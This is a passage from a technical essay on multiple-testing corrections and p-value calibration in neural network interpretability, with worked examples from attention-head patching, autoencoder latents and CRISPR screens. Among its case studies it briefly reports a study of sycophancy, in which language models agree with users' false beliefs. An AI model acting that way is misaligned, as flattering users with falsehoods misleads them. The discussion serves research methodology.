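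All three methods can fail when effects are skewed. Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference by 0.01 on 99% of prompts and raises it by 0.99 on the other 1%. The average effect is zero. But a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare ones, and then every measured effect is −0.01. The t statistic is infinite, the bootstrap averages don't vary, and only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ sign patterns are as extreme as the data, so all three methods give misleadingly tiny p-values. With 10,000 prompts, the sample will almost certainly contain about a hundred of the rare ones, and the problem largely disappears. A head that matters only for an unusual kind of prompt could easily behave like this, so researchers should plot the individual effects before trusting any of these tests.

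When a tested unit is compared with R random reference units, as in Mazaheri's ranking of head 15, the p-value is (1 + r)/(R + 1), where r is the number of reference units with effects at least as large as the tested unit's. This assumes that the tested unit is interchangeable with the reference units under the null hypothesis, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of the effects.

### Prompts that share a template

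Researchers often generate prompts by inserting different names and objects into a few sentence templates. Two prompts from the same template tend to give similar effects, so they are not independent. If each template supplies k prompts and the correlation between effects from the same template is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 500 prompts, 50 from each of 10 templates, and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the prompts carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. A t-test that ignores the templates uses a standard error 3.3 times too small, and a head with no average effect will reach p < 0.05 about 55% of the time.

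*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage, and notes that it affects the bootstrap as well. The remedy it recommends is the *clustered standard error*, which adds up the deviations within each template before squaring them:

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over templates of [Σ over prompts in the template of (dᵢ − d̄)]²

This formula would treat each template as one observation if prompts from the same template always gave identical effects, and would give roughly the ordinary standard error if those effects were uncorrelated. It is still unreliable when there are very few templates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that intervals based on the central limit theorem also fail for small sets of clustered questions.

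For the bootstrap, the researcher draws whole templates with replacement. For the sign-flip test, they give all the prompts from one template the same sign. Brain imaging researchers do this when their observations come in related groups, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls exchangeability blocks. The symmetry assumption matters more with few templates. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves that flipping whole groups works without symmetry in large samples if no group contributes more than a negligible share of the variance, but with ten templates, at least one contributes a tenth or more.

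Whether to cluster depends on how the researcher obtained the prompts and what they want to conclude. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the study's design determines whether to cluster, and that correlation within groups is not in itself a reason to do so. If the researcher filled each of these ten templates at random and wants to draw conclusions about them only, they can treat the templates as fixed and compare prompts within each. They have to cluster by template if they want to generalize to English sentences of this kind, because the ten templates are then a sample.

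### The smallest p-value a test can give

When a test relies on random draws, such as sign flips, the natural p-value is b/B, the share of the B draws that are at least as extreme as the real result. This is slightly wrong. Under the null hypothesis, the real result is like one more draw, so it is equally likely to take any rank among B + 1 values. The correct formula is therefore

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

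Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show how the wrong formula can produce false discoveries in a large family of tests. With 30,000 genes, 1,000 draws for each and no real effects, about 30 genes will have b = 0 and so a p-value of exactly zero. Those 30 will pass any correction for multiple tests. The same mistake with 32,768 autoencoder latents would produce about 33 such false discoveries.

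With B draws, the smallest p-value the correct formula can give is 1/(B + 1). A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 144 heads, each head needs p ≤ 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. No head can have a p-value that low with fewer than 2,879 draws.

The number of templates also limits how small the p-value can be. A sign-flip test on K templates has only 2ᴷ sign patterns, and in a two-sided test the observed pattern and the one with every sign reversed are always equally extreme. The p-value therefore can't go below 2/2ᴷ, even with more draws.

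| Family | Bonferroni threshold | Fewest random draws | Fewest templates (two-sided sign-flip test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tests | 0.00625 | 159 | 9 |
| 144 heads | 0.00035 | 2,879 | 13 |
| 32,768 latents | 0.0000015 | 655,359 | 21 |

With 10 templates, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so none of the 144 heads could pass, even with a million prompts. With so few patterns, the researcher should list them all.

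These are minimums. With 2,879 draws, a head passes only if no draw is as extreme as the real result, so a head whose exact p-value is 0.0001 would fail about a quarter of the time. With 28,799 draws, it would pass almost every time.

The sign-flip test has a further limit for latents that are rarely active. Setting a latent to zero has no effect on prompts where it is already inactive, and flipping the sign of a zero effect changes nothing. A latent active on 5 of 500 prompts therefore has only 32 distinct sign patterns, and its p-value can't go below 0.0625. The researcher can drop such latents before testing, based on how often they are active and without looking at their effects, which makes the family of tests smaller and the significance threshold easier to reach.

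The amount of computation depends on what the draws randomise. Sign flips reuse effects already measured, so even 655,359 flips for 32,768 latents and 500 prompts take only about 10¹³ additions, which one graphics processor can handle. Random directions and random networks need new model runs for every draw. Reference heads need no extra computation, but there are few of them, so ranking one head against the other 143 can't give a p-value below 1/144, or about 0.007. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, but this holds only for a single test.

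### A study with 500 random directions

The minimum p-value is not a problem when the family of tests is small. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied models trained on simple sequence tasks, such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity) or how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. Jiang trained a probe to read the answer from a layer's activations, removed the probe's direction from those activations while the model ran, and measured the drop in accuracy. Jiang compared this drop with the drops from removing 500 random directions in the same layer.

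With 500 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. Jiang had eight main tests (two tasks, two models and two kinds of control) and corrected them with Holm's procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. All the corrected p-values were at most 0.02. Bonferroni would raise the smallest possible p-value to only 0.016 for eight tests, but to 0.29 for 144 heads, so a head that did more damage than all 500 random directions would still not be significant. At the 0.05 level, 500 draws are enough for at most 25 tests under Bonferroni.

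Like Mazaheri, Jiang used random directions matched to the tested one. From 10,000 random candidates, Jiang chose the 200 along which the activations' variance was closest to their variance along the probe's direction. Removing the probe's direction did more damage than removing any of the 200. But for a pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so Jiang concluded that the tiny drop from removing it was uninformative.

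A p-value of 0.002 shows that altering a direction does unusual damage, but not that the model needs the information the probe read. In Jiang's experiments, a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy in every case, because other directions contained the same information. Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until new probes did much worse. On the parity task, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy after this removal, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

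### Spotting bad p-values

A researcher with hundreds of p-values can check them as a group, starting with a histogram. True null hypotheses give a flat histogram, and real effects add a peak near 0. With 32,768 latents and bins of width 0.05, each bin should hold about 1,638 true nulls, and 100 latents with strong effects would raise the first bin to about 1,735. A histogram that slopes up towards 1 suggests that the test is too conservative, and isolated spikes suggest too few sign patterns. A histogram that rises gradually towards 0 means either that the standard errors are too small or that many units have small real effects.

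The histogram is a coarse check because the p-values that matter after correction fall in a tiny part of the first bin. A *QQ plot* shows them better by plotting the sorted p-values against those expected under the null hypothesis, on a logarithmic scale that spreads out the smallest.

Geneticists summarise the whole set with the *genomic inflation factor*. They convert each p-value to a z-score (the number of standard errors from zero) and compute

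λ = median(z²) / 0.455

where 0.455 is the median of z² when every null hypothesis is true. A value near 1 is reassuring. If the researcher ignored the templates in the example above, λ would be about 10.8, the same as the factor by which they underestimated the variance. Dividing every z² by λ removes the inflation, as long as most units have no effect and the inflation is the same for all of them.

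The statistician Bradley Efron's *empirical null* estimates both the centre and the spread of the null distribution. The researcher fits a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to the middle of the histogram of z-scores, where most units should be null, and recalculates each p-value from (z − μ₀)/σ₀. Suppose μ₀ is 0 and σ₀ is 1.5. A head with z = 4 has a p-value of 0.00006 under the standard bell curve, which passes the threshold for 144 heads. Under the empirical null, its z-score falls to 2.67 and its p-value rises to 0.008, which is too large to pass.

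This typically requires at least 90% of units to have no effect. In GPT-2 small, the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified are already 18% of the model's 144 heads, and 144 z-scores are too few to estimate the middle of their distribution precisely.

The larger danger is that widespread real effects look exactly like inflation. Suppose the true average effects of the heads vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 logits. With 10,000 independent prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits between prompts, the standard error is 0.005. The z-scores then have a standard deviation of about 4.1, even though the standard errors are correct. A head with an effect of 0.05 logits has z = 10, but the empirical null divides this by 4.1, which gives z = 2.4 and a p-value of 0.015. In effect, the researcher is now testing whether the head does more than ordinary heads, rather than whether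 it has any effect. That may be the more useful hypothesis, but the researcher should choose it deliberately.

The researcher needs units known to have no effect to distinguish faulty standard errors from widespread effects, and cannot do so with λ or the empirical null alone.

### How CRISPR screens check their p-values

Geneticists face a similar problem in CRISPR screens, which also intervene on thousands of components and measure the results. A molecule called a guide RNA directs the CRISPR machinery to switch one site in a cell's DNA on or off. Researchers then measure how active each gene is in each cell. They also include *non-targeting* guides, which match no site in the genome. These guides go through the same experiment and analysis as the others, so any significant result from them is a false positive. In the screens that *Region-Level Design and Analysis of CRISPR Perturbation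 Screens with FRACTEL* reanalyses, non-targeting guides made up a tenth of the 12,723 guides.

In *SCEPTRE improves calibration and sensitivity in single-cell CRISPR screen analysis*, Barry, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined an earlier screen of 5,779 possible regulatory sites in about 207,000 cells. The screen included 50 non-targeting guides as controls, and when the original researchers paired these with every gene, the p-values were far too small. They tried to fix this by comparing all their p-values with those of the controls, but this overcorrected some pairs and undercorrected others because the size of the error differed between genes. Correcting with a single λ or a single empirical null has the same weakness.

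Barry, Wang and colleagues instead built a separate null distribution for each pair of guide and gene. Their method, SCEPTRE, estimates how likely each cell was to show the guide, given technical factors such as how thoroughly the cell was sequenced. It then uses those probabilities to reassign the guide at random 500 times, recomputing the test statistic each time. Jiang used the same number of draws, but SCEPTRE fits a smooth curve to the 500 results and calculates the p-value from the curve's tail, so the p-value can be far below 0.002. P-values that small depend on an assumption about the shape of the tail beyond the range of the draws.

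The better calibration changed many of the findings. At an FDR of 10%, SCEPTRE found 563 pairs and the original analysis found 470, but only 363 pairs appeared in both.

Barry, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Robust differential expression testing for single-cell CRISPR screens*, ran the same check on six existing methods, this time using screens with one perturbation per cell. They tested only non-targeting guides and applied a Bonferroni correction at the 10% level, so a perfect method would average at most 0.1 false discoveries per data set. On one data set, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test produced more than 9,000. On another, a popular regression method called MAST produced nearly 2,000, two versions of the widely used Seurat software produced 15 each, and a new version of SCEPTRE produced one. SCEPTRE averaged 0.7 across the data sets, which was about a tenth of the Seurat average but still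 above 0.1.

The 2024 study traced the errors to three causes. Some methods assumed the wrong distribution for gene activity. Some ignored technical factors that affected both the guide and the gene. Others relied on large-sample approximations when few cells had both the guide and any activity in the gene. Technical factors are much less of a concern in a neural network, because the researcher can apply every intervention to every prompt. The problem with large-sample approximations applies directly to latents that are active on only a few prompts.

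### A non-targeting guide for a network

The equivalent for a network would be an intervention that goes through the whole analysis and whose effect averages zero but varies between prompts as real effects do. Patching a head with its own activation doesn't qualify because the effect is exactly zero on every prompt, so it can reveal a bug in the code but not a bad standard error.

Random directions like Jiang's are closer, but they aren't always inert. Removing 256 random directions from a layer of Pythia-160M, a third of the layer's dimensions, reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on the bracket task by 42%. Non-targeting guides have a milder form of this problem because some of them do affect the cell. Barry and colleagues warn that this can undermine error control. Random directions are therefore better for judging whether a direction is special than for checking whether p-values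 are correct.

A better check on the standard errors is to test a null hypothesis that is true by construction. The researcher divides the templates at random into two equal groups and tests, for each head, whether its average effect differs between the groups. Because the division is random, the groups have no systematic difference, however important the head is. Repeating this with new divisions gives thousands of control p-values, which should spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the example with 10 templates of 50 prompts, a t-test that treated the prompts as independent would put roughly half of them below 0.05. The check is less able to detect problems caused by skewed effects, because the skew in one group largely cancels the skew in the other.

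The controls also have to resemble the real tests. Barry and colleagues use as many control pairs as real pairs and apply the same filters to both, including the requirement that at least seven cells have both the guide and some activity in the gene. For latents, this means choosing controls that are active on about as many prompts as the latents under test. Otherwise, the p-values could look well calibrated for controls active on hundreds of prompts but be badly wrong for rarer latents.

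## Choosing the family and the error rate, and computing the threshold

Suppose a researcher has patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and has a valid p-value for each one. The ten smallest are 0.00001, 0.00008, 0.0003, 0.00035, 0.0011, 0.0016, 0.0023, 0.0027, 0.006 and 0.011, and the other 134 are spread evenly from 0.02 to 1. Fifteen heads have p < 0.05, but 144 heads with no effect would produce about seven of those by chance. The researcher would report three, four or eight heads, depending on which of the four standard corrections they used. The right correction depends on what they want to claim and on how many tests could have led to the claim.

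### Matching the error rate to the claim

A researcher who names a few heads and builds on each of them should control the FWER. A single false discovery could lead them to delete the wrong head from a model, or to spend months working out what a head with no effect computes. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, give the example of linkage studies, which search the genome for regions that families inherit together with a disease. Geneticists expect one or two such regions, and a false one can waste a lot of time, so they usually keep the chance of any false positive at 5%. Shi and colleagues were in a similar position when they applied a Bonferroni correction to the edges of a circuit, because one edge wrongly classified as unnecessary was enough to fail the whole circuit.

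The FDR suits a list of candidates for further study. Researchers who compare the activity of thousands of genes expect to find hundreds of differences, and would miss most of them if they insisted on no false positives. They also plan to check the genes they find, and at an FDR of 5% they can expect about one in twenty to be a false positive. Genovese and colleagues brought this approach to brain imaging in 2002. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* argues that imaging researchers who seriously worry about false positives should design a better experiment instead of tightening the threshold.

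A researcher who selects 60 autoencoder latents to inspect closely can work the same way. At an FDR of 10%, about six of the 60 will be false discoveries. Checking those six wastes about 12 minutes if each latent takes two minutes. If each takes a week, it wastes about six weeks, and a lower FDR makes more sense.

### Which tests belong to the family

The family should include every test that could have led to the claim. If the researcher ran the same sweep on four tasks and wrote up only the one with the most striking heads, the family contains 576 tests. The Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.00035 to 0.000087, and only two of the heads pass. If the four tasks answer separate questions and the researcher reports all of them, four families of 144 are reasonable, but the chance of a false positive somewhere in the paper can be as high as 20%.

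The choice of family limits what a study can conclude, as in Pandey's (2026) study of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey identified a set of heads in each model that responded strongly both to false statements and to users with false beliefs. Pandey then used three interventions on six models: replacing the set's outputs with averages, patching in the set's activations from other prompts, and removing a "sycophancy direction" from the residual stream. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%, 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method were significant.

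Two of those 14 depend on controlling the FDR instead of the FWER. The published values imply p-values of about 0.018 for patching in Qwen3-8B and 0.012 for patching in Llama-3.1-70B. A Bonferroni correction for 18 tests requires a p-value of at most 0.0028, so it would have kept 12 of the 14.

The four non-significant results were all ablations, and they are poor evidence that the heads don't matter. Qwen3-8B already agreed with the user on every prompt before any intervention, so two of the ablations could not have made it more sycophantic. Pandey attributes the failure of one ablation in Llama-3.3-70B to the model's low initial sycophancy rate of 3.5%. That explanation is less convincing, because removing the sycophancy direction raised the same model's rate by 27 percentage points. As with rarely active latents, a researcher can leave tests that cannot succeed out of the family, here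 by checking only the initial rate.

The family of 18 supports claims about whole sets of heads and, for the sycophancy direction, about the residual stream. It doesn't cover the choice of heads, because Pandey didn't choose them by testing them one at a time. Pandey ranked the heads twice, by how much each head's output changed between true and false statements, and by how much it changed between users with correct and incorrect beliefs. Pandey kept the heads near the top of both rankings, with the cutoff at the square root of the number of heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the top of each ranking contained 15 of the 208 heads, and 13 heads were in both. In Llama-3.1-70B, it contained 72 of 5,120, and 57 were in both.

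Pandey tested the size of this overlap. If the two rankings were unrelated, about one head would appear on both lists. Pandey shuffled the heads within each layer 10,000 times in eight models, and in all eight the real overlap was larger than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). This is strong evidence that the two tasks use many of the same heads, but any one head could still be on both lists by accident. A head can also change its output a lot without affecting the answer. When Pandey patched heads individually in three of the smaller models, the effects correlated at only 0.41 to 0.61 with the measure used for the rankings. To claim that a particular head in Llama-3.1-70B causes sycophancy, a researcher who searched all the heads would need a family of 5,120 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.00001.

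### Bonferroni and Holm

The *Bonferroni correction* rejects every null hypothesis with

p ≤ α/m

where α is the significance level and m is the number of tests. In the example, three heads pass, and the fourth, at 0.00035, just misses the threshold of 0.000347.

The correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. Each of the m₀ true null hypotheses has at most an α/m chance of being falsely rejected. The chance of at least one false rejection is therefore at most m₀ × α/m, which is no more than α. This argument holds however the tests depend on one another.

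Adding up the chances gives the exact answer only if two false positives can never occur together, but assuming independence instead barely changes the threshold. For 144 independent tests, it is 1 − 0.95^(1/144), or 0.000356, which is less than 3% higher, although the fourth head passes only at this higher threshold. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* explains that rare independent events hardly ever coincide, so the threshold can be much more lenient only when the tests tend to give false positives together.

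*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and never makes fewer discoveries:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject the null hypotheses for all those before it.

Holm's procedure works because it is still dividing α by at least m₀ when it first rejects a true null hypothesis. All the rejections before that one were correct, so there were at most m − m₀ of them. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the same addition as before, the chance of this is at most α.

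In the example, the fourth head's threshold is 0.05/141 = 0.000355, so it passes. The fifth head's p-value of 0.0011 is above its threshold of 0.000357, so the procedure stops there. Holm's procedure helps more in small families. With eight tests, the last threshold is eight times the first.

Bonferroni still has the advantage of extending easily to confidence intervals. In a separate analysis, Pandey measured two effects for each of 16 feed-forward layers and checked the results by widening the 95% intervals to 99.84%, since 0.05/32 is about 0.0016. It is less clear what controlling the FDR would mean for a set of intervals.

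### Benjamini-Hochberg

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (BH) controls the FDR at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i for which the p-value is at most i × q/m.
3. Reject the null hypotheses for all the p-values up to that rank.

BH estimates what fraction of the discoveries are false. At a threshold of 0.0027, eight heads pass. Even if none of the 144 heads had an effect, only 144 × 0.0027 = 0.39 would pass on average, which is 4.9% of eight. At a threshold of 0.006, nine heads pass, but the same calculation gives 0.86 false discoveries, or 9.6% of nine. BH chooses the longest list for which this estimate is at most q, so at q = 5% it keeps eight heads.

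The length of the researcher's list depends on the same p-values as the errors, so this reasoning isn't a proof. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure controls the FDR if the p-values of the true null hypotheses are independent of one another and of the other p-values. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, is for tests that depend on one another in unknown ways.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | q-value |
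|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000347 | 0.00035 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.00008 | 0.000350 | 0.00069 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.000352 | 0.00104 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.00035 | 0.000355 | 0.00139 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.0011 | 0.000357 | 0.00174 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.0016 | 0.000360 | 0.00208 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 0.0023 | 0.000362 | 0.00243 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 0.0027 | 0.000365 | 0.00278 | 0.046 |
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.000368 | 0.00313 | 0.091 |
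| 10 | 0.011 | 0.000370 | 0.00347 | 0.150 |

With BH, every head up to the last p-value below its threshold is a discovery, whereas Holm's procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the seventh p-value were 0.0026, it would be above its BH threshold of 0.00243, but the seventh head would still be a discovery because the eighth p-value is below its threshold.

### Estimating how many units have no effect

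BH is cautious because it counts every unit as a possible false discovery, including those with real effects. If a third of the units have real effects, it overestimates the number of false discoveries by half. Storey and Tibshirani instead estimate π₀, the share of null hypotheses that are true:

π̂₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × m)

Here λ is a cutoff, such as 0.5. Units with strong effects rarely have p-values above 0.5, while half of the true null hypotheses do, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 gives roughly the number of true null hypotheses. A few real effects above the cutoff make the estimate slightly too high, which is the safer direction. A higher λ includes fewer real effects but leaves fewer p-values to count, which makes the estimate noisier. Storey and Tibshirani's automatic method computes the estimate for many values of λ, fits a smooth curve through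 them and takes its value at λ = 1.

The *q-value* of a unit is the lowest estimated FDR at which that unit would be a discovery. To calculate it:

1. Sort the p-values and estimate π₀.
2. For each rank i, compute π̂₀ × m × p/i, the estimated share of false discoveries if the list ends there.
3. Starting from the largest p-value, replace each result with the next one up the ranking if that is smaller.

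The last step is needed because a longer list sometimes has a lower estimated FDR than a shorter one. In the example, ending the list at the third head gives 0.0136, but including the fourth gives 0.0119, so both heads have a q-value of 0.0119. With π̂₀ set to 1, the same calculation gives BH-adjusted p-values. Researchers often call these q-values too, as Pandey does.

Of the 144 heads, 68 have p-values above 0.5, so π̂₀ is 68/72, or about 0.94. This lowers the eighth head's adjusted p-value from 0.049 to 0.046 and the ninth's from 0.096 to 0.091. At 5%, the researcher reports the same eight heads as with BH. The ninth head would pass only if π̂₀ were about 0.52 or less.

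Estimating π₀ makes more difference when real effects are common. Storey and Tibshirani reanalysed data on 3,170 genes from seven breast tumour samples with BRCA1 mutations and eight with BRCA2 mutations. The original researchers had found 51 genes at p < 0.001, but later used p < 0.0001 and concluded that only 9 to 11 differed. Storey and Tibshirani estimated π₀ at 67%, which means that about a third of the genes differed between the two kinds of tumour.

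| FDR level | Genes found with BH | Genes found with q-values |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21 | 80 |
| 5% | 88 | 160 |
| 7% | 153 | 231 |

An estimate of 67% has the same effect as running BH at 0.05/0.67, or about 7.5%, instead of 5%. That is why the count of 160 genes is close to the 153 that BH finds at 7%.

In the university lecture notes *HDS 3. Q-value*, Pirinen (2021) compared BH and q-values on simulated data, where the truth is known. Of 10,000 tests, 2,000 had real effects. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, BH made 1,736 discoveries, of which 7.2% were false, and q-values gave 1,839, of which 9.7% were false. The q-values came closer to the target, but they can overshoot it in a single data set because the estimate of π₀ can be too low.

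That risk is larger for a few heads than for thousands of latents, because the standard error of π̂₀ is about 0.08 with 144 independent p-values and about 0.006 with 32,768. The estimate also depends on the type of null hypothesis. With a point null and a huge number of prompts, π̂₀ will be close to zero and nearly every unit will have a small q-value. In a one-sided test against a margin, units well inside the margin have p-values close to 1, which can push π̂₀ above 1. The researcher should then set it to 1, which gives ordinary BH.

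Storey and Tibshirani recommend reporting a q-value for every gene, because they find it impractical to fix the FDR level before seeing the data. They can justify this for very large families with limited dependence between tests, where their estimates are conservative at nearly all thresholds simultaneously. A researcher testing 144 heads doesn't have this protection. The tenth head has a q-value of 0.1496, and someone who wanted to report it could easily persuade themselves that 15% was a sensible level.

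### A 5% FDR is not a 5% chance of error for each head

The 5% limit applies only to the average proportion of false discoveries. A list of eight heads can't be exactly 5% false, because a single false discovery makes it 12.5% false.

The risk of being a false discovery also differs among the eight heads on the list. If 136 heads have no effect, as estimated, the expected number of false discoveries with p-values up to 0.00035 is 136 × 0.00035, or about 0.05. Between 0.00035 and 0.0027, it is about 0.32. Each range contains four of the eight heads, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 1.2% for the four with the smallest p-values and 8% for the other four. The average is 4.6%, which is the q-value of the eighth head.

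The *local false discovery rate* takes this idea down to a single p-value. It is the probability that a unit with exactly that p-value has no effect:

local FDR(p) = π₀/f(p)

Here f(p) is the height of the histogram of all the p-values at p, scaled so that it would be 1 everywhere if every null hypothesis were true. If π₀ is 0.94 and f(p) is 20 at some p-value, the local FDR there is 0.94/20, or 4.7%.

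Storey and Tibshirani warn against reading a gene's q-value as the probability that the gene is a false positive. The gene MSH2 was eighth on their list, with a q-value of 0.013. The 1.3% applies to the top eight genes together, and MSH2 has the weakest evidence of the eight, so its own chance of being a false positive may be much higher. A list can get worse quickly towards the end. In Pirinen's simulation, switching from BH to q-values added 103 discoveries, 53 of them false, yet the share of false discoveries in the whole list was still within the 10% target.

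This can also make a weak result look better than it is. Suppose 60 of the 144 heads have overwhelming effects and the other 84 have none. At an FDR of 5%, the 61st head needs only p ≤ 61 × 0.05/144 = 0.021. On average, about 1.8 of the 84 heads with no effect will have a p-value that low by chance. These false discoveries make up only about 3% of the list, but they include every head after the 60th. A researcher can therefore make BH more lenient, even unintentionally, by adding units already known to be important. Anyone who wants to single out one head from such a list needs stronger evidence than its place on the list, such as a low local FDR or a test that controls the FWER.

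*Determination of the differentially expressed genes in microarray experiments using local FDR* points out that a researcher can also use the local FDR to compute the FDR for any chosen group of genes, such as those on one chromosome. In a network, the group could be the discoveries in a single layer. However, the local FDR requires an estimate of the histogram's height at each point. *MultipleTesting.com*, a paper about an online correction tool, describes this height as difficult to estimate precisely, and ten small p-values are far too few to estimate it from.

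Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, tried the method on a small classifier. They drew 500 random directions in a 20-unit hidden layer. For each direction, they calculated how sensitive the predicted probability of a class was to a small push along it, and scored the direction by how much this sensitivity varied between data points. They had first considered BH, but it required a separate randomisation test for every direction, and their original score reached its maximum for some directions, which ruined the p-values. So they fitted an empirical null to the 500 scores and selected the directions in the tails with a low local FDR.

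The data were points in a square, so Janik and Sankaran could plot the results. For the two classes with a mostly straight boundary, the selected directions generally pointed across that boundary, and for the class inside a circle they pointed many ways. These results are encouraging, but Janik and Sankaran did not count false discoveries, so the experiment doesn't show that the method controls the error rate.

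### Heads that pass the correction and fail a control

A correction limits how often chance produces a discovery, but a real difference can still be misinterpreted. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched the 144 heads of GPT-2 small for heads that detect whether a word has already appeared in the text. The test used 100 sets of three sentences. In each set, one sentence repeated a word, such as "doctor", another had no repetition, and the third replaced the repeated word with a synonym, such as "physician". Balogh compared how strongly each head attended from a repeated word to its first occurrence with how strongly it attended from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position.

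Balogh ran three kinds of test on each of 144 heads, at a significance level of 0.05/144. Dividing by 144 instead of 432 is enough if a head has to pass all three tests, because a head that lacks one of the properties can be selected only if it wrongly passes the test for that property. Four heads stood out, with attention to repeated words 51 to 146 times the baseline and p-values far below 10⁻²⁰.

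Balogh thought these heads might work like a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set, but it sometimes gives false alarms, which become more common as the set grows. One of the four heads, head 0 in layer 3, seemed to match this prediction. Its false alarms increased with the number of different words, and the theoretical formula explained 99% of the variation.

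But the texts with a greater variety of words were also longer. Balogh repeated the experiment with every text fixed at 200 tokens, varying only the number of different words, from 5 to 180. The head gave false alarms for 100% of the new words at every level, as did the ordinary heads used for comparison, so the earlier curve had reflected the length of the text. Balogh reclassified the head as one that attends broadly to all the earlier text, which left three of the original four heads.

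No correction for multiple tests could have prevented this mistake. A p-value of 10⁻²⁰ would pass a Bonferroni correction for five billion billion tests. The null hypothesis was that the head attends equally to repeated and unrepeated words, and rejecting it was probably correct. The mistake was in the explanation, and only an experiment that separated text length from the number of different words could reveal it. The new explanation may be incomplete, because in another experiment the head's response faded as the new word became less similar to the earlier one. That wouldn't happen if the head attended to everything equally.

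The same problem can affect patching. If the corrupted prompts contain a different name and are also longer than the clean ones, any head that responds to length may have a real effect that will pass every correction in this section.

Another of Balogh's tests is weaker than it looks, because it uses one of the criteria by which the heads were chosen. The four heads had the four highest ratios of attention to baseline among the 144, and Balogh reports p < 10⁻⁷ for this. There are about 17 million ways to choose four heads from 144, so the top four in any ranking would get a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, even if the ranking were random.

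These tests also measure attention, so they can't show what the heads cause. To test that, Balogh ablated the four heads together and measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and 13.0% on sentences without one, so the heads apparently do more than detect repetition. Replacing them with zeros instead, which Balogh considers less sound, raised perplexity by 14.3% on sentences with a repeated word and hardly changed it on the others. Replacing only the reclassified head's output with its average changed perplexity by half a percent or less on both kinds of sentence.

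## Why tests on network units depend on one another, and how to measure it

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests tend to give false positives together. Tests on a network's units often do, because the researcher measures every unit in the same model with the same prompts.

Units can depend on one another in two ways. Their effects can be *correlated*, which means that they rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. Two units can also *interact* causally, which means that intervening on both does something other than the sum of the separate effects:

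interaction = effect of u and v together − effect of u − effect of v

Correlation between tests changes how often false positives occur together, and therefore the threshold a researcher needs. Interaction between units, such as self-repair, affects how to interpret a single unit's effect.

Effects can be correlated without interacting, and can interact without being correlated. Suppose two heads both add more to the logit difference on some prompts than on others, and neither affects the other. Their effects are correlated, but the effect of removing both is exactly the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. In the earlier network where Y = A or B, the interaction is as strong as it can be, but ablating either unit alone changes nothing on any prompt, so the individual effects don't vary and can't be correlated.

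### Where the correlation comes from

Tests on different units depend on one another mainly because they use the same prompts. If the prompts are independent, the correlation between two units' average effects equals the correlation between their effects on individual prompts. Running more prompts therefore makes the errors in the averages smaller but no less correlated.

When a prompt gives the model a strong preference for one name, disabling any head that contributes to that preference has a larger effect. If differences in the strength of the preference account for half the variance in each head's effect, and the rest is independent across heads, the effects of any two of those heads have a correlation of 0.5. Templates can also make effects correlated. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and a template that produces large effects for one head may do so for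 many.

Normalising the effects adds more correlation. Suppose patching one head always restores 0.7 logits and patching another always restores 0.35, but the gap between the clean and corrupted runs varies from prompt to prompt. The raw effects don't vary, but dividing them by the gap makes them perfectly correlated. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, divides by a similar gap for each pair of prompts, but first drops the pairs where it is 0.5 or less. That removes the most extreme ratios, but the heads' effects on each remaining pair still share a denominator.

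The architecture also contributes to the dependence between tests. All the heads add their outputs to the residual stream, and the model rescales this running total before turning it into logits. When the total is large, the rescaling shrinks every head's direct contribution. Heads also work in chains. In the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, some heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Ablating a head anywhere in this chain changes the output largely through the same copying heads, so the effects will tend to be large on the same prompts.

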